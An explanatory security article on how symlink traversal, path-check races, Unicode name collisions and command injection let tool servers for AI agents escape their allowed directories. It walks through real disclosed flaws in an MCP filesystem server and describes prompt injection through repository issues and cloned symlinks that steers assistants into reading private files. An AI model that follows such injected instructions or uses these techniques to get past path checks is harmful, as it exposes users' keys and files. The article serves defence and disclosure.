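# Symlink traversal and command injection in agent tool servers: OS-level containment and input validation as defences

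## What is an agent tool server, and what does escaping its sandbox mean?

An agent tool server is a program that offers an AI model functions to call, such as reading a file, running a Git command or querying a database. It turns some of the model's text into actions on a real machine, so it has the security problems of any program that opens files or runs commands for someone it cannot fully trust. Two recurring problems are symlink traversal and command injection. In symlink traversal, a symbolic link (a filesystem entry that redirects the operating system to another path) leads a file tool outside the directory its developer meant it to stay in. In command injection, a value meant as data reaches a shell, which parses part of it as a further command. Developers can defend against both with checks in the server's own code (input validation) or with operating system limits on the server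 process that apply whatever its code does (OS-level containment).

AI applications usually communicate with tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic popularised in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes it as the de facto standard. The project's July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports nearly half a billion downloads a month across its main development kits. Automated builds download the same package repeatedly, so downloads are a poor measure of how many servers are running, but the protocol is plainly in wide use.

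### The life of a tool call

The host is the AI application that runs the model and connects to tool servers; the Model Context Protocol documentation gives Claude Code and Claude Desktop as examples. The host contains a separate client for each server connection. The server supplies the tools and can run remotely or on the user's own computer. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host and that a server should receive only the information it needs.

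Suppose a user, Ana, asks her assistant to summarise the release notes in her project. She has set up a file server with `/home/ana/project` as its allowed directory, and the file tool should touch nothing outside it. The client has already sent the server a `tools/list` request, and the server has replied with a name, a description and an input schema for each tool. The schema describes the tool's arguments in JSON; for a tool named `read_file`, it might specify a single string, `path`. The host gives the model these descriptions along with Ana's request. The model picks `read_file` and writes the arguments itself. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses the term "model-controlled" for this arrangement, in which Ana never has to name a tool. The client then sends a message like the one below, though a real request would also include the protocol version and some other metadata.

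```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_file",
    "arguments": { "path": "/home/ana/project/notes/release.md" }
  }
}
```

On the server, a library parses the JSON and passes the argument to a handler, the function that the developer wrote for this tool. In outline:

```python
def read_file(path):
    if not inside_allowed_directory(path):
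        raise ValueError("path outside allowed directory")
    return open(path).read()
```

The last line leads to a system call, a request from the program to the operating system's kernel. The kernel resolves the path one component at a time, following any links, checks the file's permissions against the identity of the process, and returns either an open file or an error. The handler reads the text, the server wraps it in a JSON result, and the host adds the result to the model's next input.

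The kernel decides whether a process can open a file based on the process's identity. It doesn't use the allowed directory, which is a string in the server's memory that only the `if` line uses. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) defines the common arrangement for local servers, in which the client launches the server as a subprocess and exchanges JSON messages with it over standard input and standard output. A subprocess normally inherits its parent's user account, so unless someone has arranged otherwise, Ana's file server can open whatever Ana can, including her SSH keys and her other projects. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that clients warn users of this. A remote server runs under whatever account its operator chose, and the files at risk there belong to the operator and perhaps to other customers.

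### Why the arguments are untrusted

The arguments are untrusted even though Ana and the developer of her file server are honest, because the model composes them from everything in its context. That includes Ana's request, but also web pages, README files, issue comments and the results of earlier tool calls, much of which other people wrote. If a stranger opens an issue on Ana's repository that includes a request to read a particular path, and Ana asks the assistant to sort the new issues, the next `tools/call` may carry the stranger's path. This is called prompt injection, in which text the model reads causes it to act on an outsider's instructions. The NSA therefore recommends treating every tool output as untrusted input to the next stage, even when it comes from a component the operator has vetted.

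The conversation stays with the host, so the handler receives a path with no record of whether Ana typed it or a stranger suggested it. Any check therefore has to rely on the path itself and the state of the filesystem.

The attacker controls some text that the model will read, and can try to use it to control which tool the model calls and with what arguments. If the text comes from a repository that Ana clones, the attacker also controls files on her disk, and these can include symbolic links, which Git stores and can recreate. The attacker has no account on Ana's machine and does not control her prompt, the host's settings, the server's code, the list of allowed directories or the kernel.

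A malicious server can also attack the host that connects to it. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server's tool descriptions manipulated a client into exposing a user's WhatsApp messages. This is a different problem from a bug in a legitimate server, and checks inside the malicious server can't prevent it. Anyone who can reach a server over a network without authentication can also send it arguments directly, which makes the bugs described here easier to exploit because the attacker doesn't need a model to follow their instructions.

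Under MCP, hosts should let a human refuse tool calls, and clients should show the user the inputs before sending them. A careful user would notice a request for an SSH key, but could not tell from the path `/home/ana/project/docs/guide.md` whether `docs` is an ordinary directory or a symlink to somewhere else.

A model may also retry after the server refuses a call. The Model Context Protocol specification classes a failed input check as a tool execution error, and clients should pass such errors to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. This is sensible for a date in the wrong format, but with a path check it may give a model under an outsider's influence several attempts, with an error message after each failure.

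### Two things called a sandbox

Developers use the word "sandbox" for a path check like the `if` line in the handler above, where a function compares each requested path with a list of allowed directories. They also use it for a limit that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces on the whole process. An example is a container (an isolated environment with its own view of the filesystem) in which `/home/ana/project` is the only part of Ana's home directory that exists.

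An attacker can escape the check in the server's code without exploiting a flaw in the kernel. The process already has permission to open Ana's private files, and only a test in the handler stops it from doing so. If the attacker finds a path that passes the test but leads to one of those files, the kernel will open the file as it would any other file of Ana's.

Escaping an operating-system limit is harder. The kernel blocks access to anything outside the limit, so the attacker needs a bug in whatever enforces it or a mistake in its configuration, such as a container started with the whole home directory mounted inside. An advisory about a "sandbox escape" in a file server can therefore describe only a failed path comparison. That failure may still do serious harm, because without an operating-system limit around the server, it exposes every file that the user account can read and, if the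 tool also writes, every file that the account can change.

Command injection bypasses the list of allowed directories because the injected command runs in a new process, which has the server's permissions but never executes the handler's path check. As a child of the server, this process normally inherits the server's operating-system limits.

MCP's "roots" feature lets a client tell a server which directories it considers relevant. Roots are easy to mistake for a sandbox, but Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) describes them as informational guidance rather than access control, and the protocol does not enforce them. The July 2026 version deprecates the feature, and the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change cites low adoption and the fact that servers need not respect roots. Developers who relied on roots should now pass directories through tool parameters, resource addresses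 or the server's configuration. These options differ greatly in security. The model supplies tool parameters, so an attacker who can influence the model can also change a directory passed that way, whereas whoever installed the server sets the directory in its configuration.

### Names for the weaknesses

Security researchers sort flaws by type using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed catalogue. Its entry on links is MITRE's *CWE-59*. Four of the catalogue's types are relevant here.

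| Identifier | Name | What goes wrong | Harmless example of an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-22 | Path traversal | The path itself leads out of the allowed directory | `/home/ana/project/../diary.txt` |
| CWE-59 | Link following | The path names a link that leads to an unintended file | `/home/ana/project/docs/plan.txt`, where `docs` is a link to another directory |
| CWE-78 | OS command injection | A shell parses part of the value as a command | `notes.txt; echo hello` |
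| CWE-88 | Argument injection | A program reads the value as one of its options | `--version` in place of a branch name |

Path traversal and link following can both end at the same file. A handler can in principle detect path traversal from the path string alone, but with link following the string may contain nothing suspicious, so the handler has to check the filesystem to learn where the path leads. The other two differ in whether a shell is involved. A server that starts Git directly, without a shell, is safe from the semicolon in the table, but Git may still interpret a value that begins with a dash as an option.

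Neither kind of injection usefully describes attacks on a tool whose declared purpose is to run any command the model writes, because the tool's developer has not separated data from commands. The safety of such a tool depends on human approval and operating-system limits.

A CVE number, such as CVE-2025-49596, identifies one publicly disclosed vulnerability in a product, and a CWE number identifies a type of mistake. A CVSS score rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, what privileges the attack needs and how much harm it can do.

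All four weaknesses are much older than AI agents. *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, separates traditional threats that AI and MCP amplify from new attacks. Path traversal and command injection are traditional threats. An agent gives outsiders another way to exploit them, because its model may pass an outsider's string to a handler on a machine the outsider could not otherwise reach.

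### What the MCP specification requires

The current version of the specification is dated 2026-07-28, its release date. Like most internet standards, it uses MUST for an absolute requirement and SHOULD for a recommendation that implementers may ignore with good reason.

The Model Context Protocol page on tools states that servers MUST "validate all tool inputs", and it also sets requirements for access controls, rate limits and output sanitising. It does not define what validation means for a path or for a value that will be passed to a shell. The input schema does little by itself, because a `path` of type string accepts any path. The NSA goes further and asks for checks against well-defined schemas, expected ranges and the context in which the server will use the data. In its example, an attacker manipulates the "context" parameter of a mathematical tool to trigger file access, while the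 mathematics itself looks valid.

*Security Best Practices* recommends (as a SHOULD) that clients run local servers in a sandbox with minimal default privileges, restrict their access to files and the network, and let users grant more where a server needs it. The page suggests containers, application sandboxes or chroot, a Unix system call that changes the directory a process treats as the root of the filesystem. It mostly addresses malicious startup commands and malicious server packages, though it also lists bugs in legitimate servers as a cause of data loss. The page on the stdio transport, which governs how a client launches a server, sets no rule about privileges, so a host can follow every MUST on these pages and still start each server with all of the user's permissions.

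*Security Best Practices* is undated, but it refers to the 2026-07-28 version, and the security company Adversa AI reports in *Top MCP security resources* (2026) that the page was refreshed on the day of that release. Much of the page concerns authorisation. It has no section on path traversal through tool arguments or on tool arguments that reach a shell. It does cover shell injection by a server against a client. A client MUST NOT use shell commands to open a web address that a server supplies for authorisation, because a hostile server could hide commands in the address. The page gives server developers no equally specific rule for handling the strings that a model sends.

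The protocol could not enforce such a rule, because it governs the messages and not what a handler does with them. The NSA's guidance of May 2026, which predates the current version of the protocol, quotes MCP's own documentation to the same effect and advises organisations to add their own controls. It recommends isolating tool execution at the operating-system level, with AppContainer on Windows or with seccomp, AppArmor or SELinux on Linux, and explicitly denying access to any files and internal networks that a server does not need.

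## How does a symbolic link take a file tool outside its allowed directory?

When a program opens a symbolic link, the kernel follows the path stored in the link and opens whatever is there. The program doesn't detect this unless its developer wrote code to check for links. Links let one file appear in several locations, or let a directory move without breaking programs that use its old name. They become a security problem when a file tool uses only the text of a path to decide whether a file is in its allowed directory.

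### How the kernel resolves a path

The kernel reads a path from left to right, one component (the text between two slashes) at a time, and keeps track of the directory it has reached. If the path begins with a slash, the kernel starts at the root of the filesystem. Otherwise it starts at the process's working directory. What it does next depends on the component:

- If the component is an ordinary directory, the kernel enters it, provided that the process has permission to search it.
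- A `.` changes nothing, and `..` moves up to the parent directory.
- If the component is a link that stores a relative path, the kernel follows that path from the directory containing the link, then continues with the remaining components.
- If the component is a link that stores an absolute path, the kernel goes back to the root, follows the stored path from there, then continues with the remaining components.

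Symbolic links can form a loop, so the kernel returns an error after following too many in one path (the limit on Linux is 40).

Suppose a server's allowed directory is `/srv/work`, and inside it is a link, `/srv/work/notes`, that stores the path `/srv/private/notes`. A tool call asks for `/srv/work/notes/june.txt`. The kernel resolves this path as follows:

1. It starts at `/`, finds `srv` and enters `/srv`.
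2. It finds `work` and enters `/srv/work`.
3. It finds `notes`, which is a link to an absolute path. It returns to `/`, with `srv/private/notes/june.txt` left to resolve.
4. It enters `/srv`, `/srv/private` and `/srv/private/notes`, which are all ordinary directories.
5. It finds `june.txt` and opens it.

The tool has now read `/srv/private/notes/june.txt`, although the path it received begins with the allowed directory and contains no `..`. If the link had stored the relative path `../private/notes` instead, the kernel would have continued from `/srv/work` at step 3, gone up to `/srv` and reached the same file.

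A symbolic link only stores a path as text, so its creator doesn't need access to the target, and the target doesn't even have to exist. Someone who can't read `/srv/private` can therefore place a link to it where the server will find it, and the server will open the target with its own permissions. The link grants no new permissions, so the server gets an error if its process can't read the target.

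Links also change the meaning of `..`. If `/srv/work/notes` is a link to `/srv/private/notes`, the kernel follows the link in `/srv/work/notes/../diary.txt` before it processes the `..`, so it moves up to `/srv/private` and opens `/srv/private/diary.txt`. A reader who cancels `notes` against `..` would expect it to open `/srv/work/diary.txt`.

A few system calls act on a link itself when the link is the last component of the path. For example, `lstat` reports whether an entry is a link, `readlink` returns the stored path, and deleting a link does not delete its target. But opening a link normally opens its target.

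### Three ways to check a path

The weakest of the usual checks tests whether the requested path starts with the allowed directory's path, as in `path.startswith("/srv/work")`. This accepts `/srv/work_old/plan.txt`, which is in a neighbouring directory whose name begins the same way. Adding a slash to the end of the allowed path fixes this, because `/srv/work_old/` doesn't start with `/srv/work/`. But the check still accepts `/srv/work/../private/diary.txt`, in which `..` leads out of the allowed directory.

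A better check normalises the path first. Normalising edits only the text of the path, removing every `.` component and each `..` along with the component before it. Python's `os.path.normpath` and Node.js's `path.resolve` both do this, turning the last example into `/srv/private/diary.txt`. The handler can then split the normalised path at its slashes and require the first two components to be `srv` and `work`. This also rejects the neighbouring directory, because `work_old` is not equal to `work`.

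Normalising a path doesn't read the disk, so it can't detect symbolic links, and at least two published file servers have had this problem. OSV's *GHSA-j893-m93w-jwjw* (2026), an entry in an open-source vulnerability database, describes it in version 3.4.0 of fast-filesystem-mcp, which checked paths with `path.resolve`. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67366* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a similar flaw in version 0.5.8 of @sylphxltd/filesystem-mcp. That server checked the path before resolving links, and the Node.js function that read the file then followed them.

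Comparing path components doesn't help much if the path still contains links or `..`. In *FastMCPのファイル公開、相対パス判定はresolve後に*, the developer hironakamura_ai tested FileResource in FastMCP, a library for building tool servers, and read two files outside the public folder. One path went through a link and the other used `..`. Python's `is_relative_to` returned true for both because it compares components without resolving the path first.

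The strongest of the three checks uses the canonical path, which is the absolute path with every link, `.` and `..` resolved. Programs usually get it from the `realpath` function, which follows links on the disk as the kernel would. For `/srv/work/notes/june.txt`, `realpath` returns `/srv/private/notes/june.txt`. The check then compares this path with the allowed directory, component by component, and refuses the request.

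The table below shows how the three checks treat five requests. The "normalised" and "canonical" columns both assume a comparison by components.

| Requested path | File the kernel opens | String prefix | Normalised | Canonical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/srv/work/plan.txt` | `/srv/work/plan.txt` | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| `/srv/work_old/plan.txt` | `/srv/work_old/plan.txt` | Wrongly accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
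| `/srv/work/../private/diary.txt` | `/srv/private/diary.txt` | Wrongly accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| `/srv/work/notes/june.txt` | `/srv/private/notes/june.txt` | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly accepts | Refuses |
| `/srv/work/notes/../diary.txt` | `/srv/private/diary.txt` | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly accepts | Refuses |

In the last row, the normalised text is `/srv/work/diary.txt`, which looks fine. If the handler checks that text but opens the original string, it opens a different file from the one it checked.

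The canonical check has to resolve the allowed directory as well as the requested path. On macOS, for example, `/tmp` is itself a link to `/private/tmp`. If an operator configures `/tmp/work` and the server compares canonical request paths with that unresolved string, it will refuse every legitimate file. The handler should also open the canonical path it checked, because the original string may still contain a link.

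LM Studio's *src / pathSafety.ts*, a piece of community code, compares the paths by computing the relative path from the allowed directory to the requested file. It refuses the request if the result begins with `..` or is absolute. The relative path from `/srv/work` to `/srv/work_old` is `../work_old`, so the function refuses it. The test for an absolute result is needed on Windows, where no relative path leads from one drive to another. The function would refuse a legitimate file named `..draft` at the top of the allowed directory, which is a nuisance but not a security problem.

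### The prefix flaw in Anthropic's file server

Anthropic's reference filesystem server is a Node.js program that lets an AI application read, write and list files. The operator gives the server a list of allowed directories at startup. In July 2025 the security company Cymulate disclosed two flaws in how the server enforced that list, both found by its researcher Elad Beber.

CVE-2025-53110 is a prefix-matching flaw, as in the `/srv/work_old` example. Beber reports in *EscapeRoute* that the server normalised each requested path, which resolved any `..`, but then compared it with the allowed directories using JavaScript's `startsWith`. In his demonstration, the allowed directory was `/private/tmp/allow_dir`, but the server also gave access to `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials` because its path starts with the same string. The flaw affected listing, reading and writing.

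This flaw exposed only files and directories whose paths began with the same characters as an allowed path, but people often name backups and old versions this way. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a security blog post, gives the example of a user who shares `/mnt/finance/data` and unknowingly shares `/mnt/finance/data-archived` as well. The blogger found the flaw independently while quickly reviewing the public source code. He reported it on 1 June 2025, and Anthropic replied that it was already tracking the issue.

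### The link flaw in the same server

CVE-2025-53109 is harder to spot, because the server did compute the canonical path and did reject it when it was outside the allowed directories. The rejection then got lost in the function's own error handling. In outline, and translated into Python, the function worked like this (`realpath` here raises an error if the file doesn't exist, as it does in Node.js):

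```python
def validate(path):
    path = normalise(path)
    if not starts_with_allowed(path):
        raise AccessDenied("path outside allowed directories")
    try:
        real = realpath(path)
        if not starts_with_allowed(real):
            raise AccessDenied("link target outside")
        return real
    except Exception:
        # intended for files that do not exist yet
        parent = realpath(dirname(path))
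        if not starts_with_allowed(parent):
            raise AccessDenied("parent outside")
        return path
```

Suppose `/srv/work/june.txt` is a link to `/srv/private/notes/june.txt`, and a tool call asks to read it.

1. The text of the path starts with `/srv/work`, so it passes the opening test.
2. `realpath` returns `/srv/private/notes/june.txt`.
3. This is outside the allowed directory, so the function correctly raises an "access denied" error.
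4. The `except` block catches the error, because it catches every error raised inside the `try` block.
5. The block looks up the parent of the requested path, which is `/srv/work`, and finds that it is allowed.
6. The function returns `/srv/work/june.txt`. The tool opens that path, and the kernel follows the link to the private file.

The developer wrote the `except` block only for the case where `realpath` fails because the file doesn't exist yet. But the block also caught an "access denied" error and handled it the same way, because it didn't check which error had occurred.

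The flaw could be exploited only when the link was the last component of the path. With the directory link from the earlier example, a request for `/srv/work/notes/june.txt` would fail, because the parent directory resolves to `/srv/private/notes` and the fallback rejects it. A request for `/srv/work/notes` itself would succeed, because its parent is `/srv/work`, and a listing tool would then show the names of the private files. A developer who tested only files below a linked directory would have concluded that the function worked.

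Beber combined the two flaws in his demonstration. An attacker with a low-privilege account on the machine created a directory next to the allowed one, with a name that began with the same characters. The attacker then put a link to a system file there and asked Claude, which was running for a more privileged user, to read the contents. Using the neighbouring directory meant the attacker didn't need permission to write to the allowed one. An attacker who has that permission needs only the link flaw.

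This attacker is stronger than the one in Ana's case, who has no account on her machine. None of the server functions Beber describes creates links, so an outsider has to get the link onto the disk another way, such as through a cloned repository. IT Brew's *Coding assistants can be tricked by malicious symlinks* reports that Maor Dokhanian of the security company Wiz hid links in repositories under ordinary names, such as that of a configuration file, and found that they could trick six leading AI coding assistants into accessing files outside the project.

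During Beber's tests, Claude opened a directory that was not on its list of allowed directories. When it checked the list again, it commented that the access might be a security vulnerability. Because this check came after the access, it would not have protected the files.

### Why writing a file often means running code

A flaw that lets an attacker write to any file usually lets them run commands too, because computers run the contents of many files automatically. Operating systems run startup scripts and scheduled tasks, shells run configuration files whenever a user opens a terminal, and applications load plugins and libraries from known locations. Commands that an attacker adds to one of these files will run the next time the system or a program loads it.

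Beber demonstrated this on macOS by using the link flaw to make the server write a launch agent, a settings file that tells macOS to start a program when a user logs in. At the next login, the Calculator app opened. An attacker could have run any program with that user's permissions. Beber says that if the server had been running as root (the administrator account on Unix systems), an attacker could have taken control of the whole machine.

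Writing a file doesn't always let an attacker run code. The Hacker News' *Critical AdonisJS Bodyparser Flaw (CVSS 9.2) Enables Arbitrary File Write on Servers* (2026) quotes the maintainers of a Node.js web framework that had a path traversal flaw. They say that code execution is possible if the attacker can overwrite application code, startup scripts or configuration files that the system later runs or loads. Whether this works depends on filesystem permissions, how the software is deployed and how the application behaves. An attacker can overwrite much less if the server's account can write only to a single data directory. But a local tool server normally has all of its user's permissions, which normally include permission to change that user's startup files.

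Flaws that only let an attacker read files can also lead to further access, because those files may contain passwords or keys. The same article describes a flaw in jsPDF, a library for generating PDFs, that copied the contents of local files into the PDFs it produced. The security company Endor Labs listed credentials among the data this could expose.

### How to handle files that do not exist yet

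The reference server needed a fallback because `realpath` fails on a file that doesn't exist yet, such as `/srv/work/new.txt` when a tool is asked to create it. If the server refused every path that failed to resolve, it could never create a file. The handler has to resolve the parent directory and check that instead.

Skipping the check for files that don't exist yet would be worse. donliggett points out in *mcp-filesystem*, another file server, that servers which only resolve existing files will create new ones through a linked directory. In the running example, a request to write `/srv/work/notes/new.txt` would put the file in `/srv/private/notes`.

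The fallback should therefore run only when the error means "does not exist". Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, written in Go, checks the parent directory only when the file is missing and immediately returns any other error from resolving the path. Go functions return errors as ordinary values, so there is no `except` block that could catch a refusal by accident.

This rule still fails for a dangling or broken link, which is a link whose target doesn't exist. Suppose `/srv/work/new.txt` links to `/srv/private/new.txt`, and the private file doesn't exist. `realpath` reports that the file doesn't exist, and the parent `/srv/work` passes the check. An ordinary call to create the file then follows the link and creates `/srv/private/new.txt`. To prevent this, the handler has to check whether the last component of the path is itself a link. Another piece of community code on LM Studio treats a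 broken link as a separate failure from a missing file.

A function that covers these cases could look like this in Python:

```python
from pathlib import Path

def resolve_inside(allowed, requested):
    root = Path(allowed).resolve(strict=True)
    path = Path(requested)
    try:
        real = path.resolve(strict=True)
    except FileNotFoundError:
        if path.is_symlink():
            raise PermissionError("broken link")
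        real = path.parent.resolve(strict=True) / path.name
    if not real.is_relative_to(root):
        raise PermissionError("outside allowed directory")
    return real
```

With `strict=True`, `resolve` raises an error if any part of the path is missing. The `try` block contains only this call, and the `except` block catches only the error for a missing file. The comparison with the allowed directory comes after both blocks, so every path goes through it and nothing in the function can catch the refusal. `is_relative_to` is safe here because both paths are already canonical. If the parent directory is missing too, the second call to `resolve` fails and the function refuses the request, so a tool that creates nested directories has to create them one at a time.

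The function returns the canonical path, and the tool should open that path rather than the original string. Someone who can change the directory between the check and the opening can still swap in a link. Preventing that race requires safer ways of opening files, which the next section covers.

Tools that search or list whole directory trees need to run the containment check on every entry. *iceener/files-stdio-mcp-server* (Eve, 2026), a report to the oss-security mailing list, describes a server that checked only the starting directory. The server refused a direct request to read a file through a linked directory, but when asked to search the parent directory, it followed the same link and returned text from the same file. The search function looked up each entry with `stat`, which follows links, and did not repeat the containment check as it descended. Eve, which signs as an automated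 security researcher, reports reproducing this on a running copy of the server. The maintainer had not replied by the time of the report, a day after Eve first wrote to him.

### The fix and the severity scores

Beber reported both flaws to Anthropic on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the reports on 1 May and released a patch on 1 July, 93 days after the reports.

The patch had to fix two separate problems, because correcting the prefix comparison would not have stopped the `except` block from discarding refusals. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) link to different code changes. According to Embrace The Red, the release with the prefix fix also rewrote large parts of the server to support MCP's roots feature. When Eve examined the server in September 2026, the server resolved the real path of every entry in a recursive operation and checked it with a dedicated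 function, `isPathWithinAllowedDirectories`.

The advisories differ on which versions are affected, partly because the package switched from version numbers such as 0.6.2 to date-based ones. GitLab lists all versions up to 0.6.2, and those from 2025.1.14 up to but not including 2025.7.1. The maintainers' advisory on the prefix flaw, *Path validation bypass via colliding path prefix* (dsp-ant, 2025), gives 0.6.3 as a patched version in one place but 0.6.4 as the version to upgrade to in another. It also ends the affected date-based range at 2025.3.28. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) also gives 0.6.4 for the link flaw. All of them list 2025.7.1 as containing the fixes.

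The severity scores also differ. GitLab rates the link flaw 9.6 out of 10 (critical), while OSV rates it 7.3 and Wiz's *CVE-2025-53109* rates it 8.4 (both high). GitLab also rates the prefix flaw 9.6, while Beber rates it 7.3.

Much of the difference between GitLab's score of 9.6 and OSV's 7.3 comes from the scoring method, since GitLab uses CVSS version 3.1 and OSV uses version 4.0. They also judge the attack differently. In both ratings, the attacker needs no privileges but a user has to take some part. GitLab rates the attack as simple and the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. OSV adds that certain conditions must already hold on the target machine, which fits a flaw that depends on a suitable link being there. It also records no loss of confidentiality or integrity in the server itself and assigns that damage to other systems. The severity on a particular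 machine depends mostly on what the server's account can read and change, which neither score measures.

Version 2025.7.1 is the minimum version that fixes these two flaws, but later versions have had problems of their own. In November 2026, the developer rulestack (2026) reported an advisory for a regression in the filesystem server and another for the reference Git server in *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out*.

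Some problems on Windows also appear to be unresolved. *Why does the official MCP filesystem server keep breaking on Windows?* (2026), a page from AgentKit Works, which sells add-ons for AI agents, lists four issues that were open in November 2026. Two are relevant to security. One is an incompletely fixed flaw that involves swapping a parent directory. The other involves alternate data streams, a Windows feature that lets one file hold several sets of contents under names such as `file.txt:stream`. According to the page, such paths get past the server's validation, which was written for ordinary filenames.

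## Why can a path check that looks correct still fail?

A file tool that checks a path usually looks it up twice. The handler resolves the path to decide whether it leads inside the allowed directory. It then passes the path to the kernel, which resolves it again from the beginning to open the file. The check works only if both lookups reach the same file.

The path check and the later file operation can reach different files if someone changes the directory in between. A check can also fail because the filesystem treats two names as the same file when the handler treats them as different, or because the path leads elsewhere through something other than a symbolic link. All of these failures can happen without a coding mistake like the one in the reference filesystem server's error handler.

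### A link that appears after the check

Suppose a file tool uses the `resolve_inside` function from earlier and receives a request for `/srv/work/drafts/june.txt`. At first, `drafts` is an ordinary directory, but another process can write to `/srv/work`. The times below are illustrative.

| Time | File server | Other process |
|---|---|---|
| 0 µs | Resolves the path, finds no links and accepts it | |
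| 40 µs | | Renames `drafts` to `drafts-old` |
| 55 µs | | Creates a link named `drafts` that stores `/srv/private/notes` |
| 90 µs | Opens `/srv/work/drafts/june.txt` and gets `/srv/private/notes/june.txt` | |

The check can fail because of a time-of-check to time-of-use race, in which something replaces a file or directory after the program checks it but before the program uses it. The function may return the correct canonical path, but that path is only a string describing the disk at the time of the check. If the server opens the path 90 µs later, the kernel follows whatever links exist then. A second check just before the open would leave less time for such a change but not prevent it.

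The outsider in Ana's case has no account on her machine, so something already running there has to make the replacement. It could be a build script, another user of a shared directory, a second tool server, or the file server itself, if that server has a tool for moving files and handles several calls at once.

The race helps an attacker only if the process that makes the replacement has fewer permissions than the file server. A build script that runs with all of Ana's permissions can read her private files directly. But if she runs the script in a container that shares only her project directory, and the file server runs outside the container, the script can use the race to make the server read a file that the script can't. If the server then writes the contents into the project, or the model does so through another tool, the script can read them there.

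### Why a rare race is no defence

An attacker can usually try a race many times. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 0.1% chance per try, the attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding within 693 tries and about a 99.3% chance within 5,000.

At ten tries a second, 5,000 tries take just over eight minutes. If the attacker has to get a model to make every call, and each call takes three seconds, the same number takes about four hours, and a user who approves each call would probably notice. Rate limits and human approval therefore help. But real tries aren't independent, and an attacker may improve the odds by slowing the server down, for example by keeping the disk busy.

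The same problem affected sysjail, a program that confined processes on OpenBSD and NetBSD. It intercepted system calls, read their arguments from the process's memory and decided whether to allow each call. The kernel then read them from memory again to carry out the call. A second process sharing that memory could leave an acceptable path there during the check and replace it before the kernel read it.

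The security researcher Robert Watson described races of this kind in several such programs in 2007, and sysjail's developers abandoned the project in 2009. These programs ran their checks right at the system call, much closer to the kernel's work than a check in a tool handler, but they could still lose the race because the check and the call were separate operations.

### Different names for the same file

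On macOS, two different strings can name the same file. The Apple File System (APFS) ignores letter case by default, so `Plan.txt` and `plan.txt` open the same file. It also ignores some differences in how Unicode, the standard for encoding text, represents a character. For example, "é" can be one character or an "e" followed by a separate accent.

Programs can convert text to a single representation through Unicode normalisation, which is unrelated to removing `..` from a path. The two common forms are NFC, which combines letters and accents, and NFD, which separates them. To ignore letter case, programs use case folding, which replaces each character with a common form. Full case folding turns "ß" into "ss", so `straße.txt` and `strasse.txt` are the same file on a default APFS volume. Python shows why a developer might miss this:

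```python
import unicodedata

"ß".lower() == "ss"                        # False
unicodedata.normalize("NFC", "ß") == "ss"  # False
"ß".casefold() == "ss"                     # True
```

JavaScript has no standard string method for full case folding, and its `toLowerCase` leaves "ß" unchanged.

On 16 November 2026, CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a note on this problem titled *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (VU#604762). It lists flaws in the following tools.

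| Tool | What it does | Effect of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| HashiCorp go-slug | Packages files for upload to Terraform, an infrastructure tool | Can upload sensitive files that `.terraformignore` excludes |
| Deno | Runs JavaScript under permission rules | Can allow access to files that a deny rule covers |
| libarchive | Creates and extracts archives | Can overwrite files or bypass a directory exclusion |
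| setuptools | Builds Python packages | Can include files that `MANIFEST.in` excludes |
| Yarn | Packages and publishes JavaScript code | Has a related flaw in how it applies `.npmignore` |

Normalisation does fix the setuptools flaw, which involves the two ways of writing accents. Cybernews' *Hackers can overwrite sensitive files on macOS using a filename trick* illustrates the libarchive flaw with an archive entry named `paßwd` that overwrites `/etc/passwd`, a system file. An ordinary user's programs don't have permission to write to that file, so the user's own configuration files are more realistic targets.

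Most of these flaws affect rules that exclude or deny particular names. A deny rule for `secrets.txt` misses `SECRETS.TXT` if the program compares the strings exactly, and macOS then opens the protected file. An allow rule with the same flaw is safer, because it refuses any spelling the developer didn't list. The Deno advisory in the vulnerability database GCVE therefore recommends that users who can't upgrade prefer allow rules.

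If a tool server's check compares the allowed directory's name exactly, an unusual spelling of that name normally leads only to an unnecessary refusal. Unusual spellings are dangerous when the server allows a whole project but blocks certain files inside it, such as `.env`, which often holds passwords, because the spelling may not match the blocked name.

The AI code editor Cursor had this problem. It protected files such as `.cursor/mcp.json`, which controls a project's tool servers, but its check of their names was case-sensitive. The security company Lakera reports that an attacker on Windows or macOS could change these files by capitalising their names differently, and possibly run code. Cursor 1.7 fixed the flaw by normalising paths and ignoring case when comparing them.

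A path check can still fail after resolving links, because Python's `os.path.realpath` and Node.js's callback-based `fs.realpath` both keep the caller's letter case, so the resolved path may not match the name on the deny list. CERT/CC advises developers to compare paths the way the filesystem resolves names. Deno now does this on macOS by converting both paths to NFC and folding their case.

A general-purpose server can't tell from the operating system alone whether to ignore case when comparing paths. A macOS user can format a volume to distinguish case, and Linux's ext4 filesystem can ignore case in selected directories. For files that already exist, the server can compare identities instead of names. On Unix systems, `stat` returns a device number and an inode number, which together identify a file under any spelling. This doesn't work for a protected file that doesn't exist yet, so it's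 safer to keep sensitive files out of the allowed directory.

Name collisions can also defeat protections against symlinks. CERT/CC's *Arbitrary File Overwrite in Develar app-builder (zipx.Unzip) via Symlink Following on macOS* (2026) describes a build tool that extracted archives without accounting for different spellings that macOS treats as the same name. If an archive contains a link under one spelling and a file under another, the extractor handles them as separate entries, but macOS follows the existing link when the extractor writes the file.

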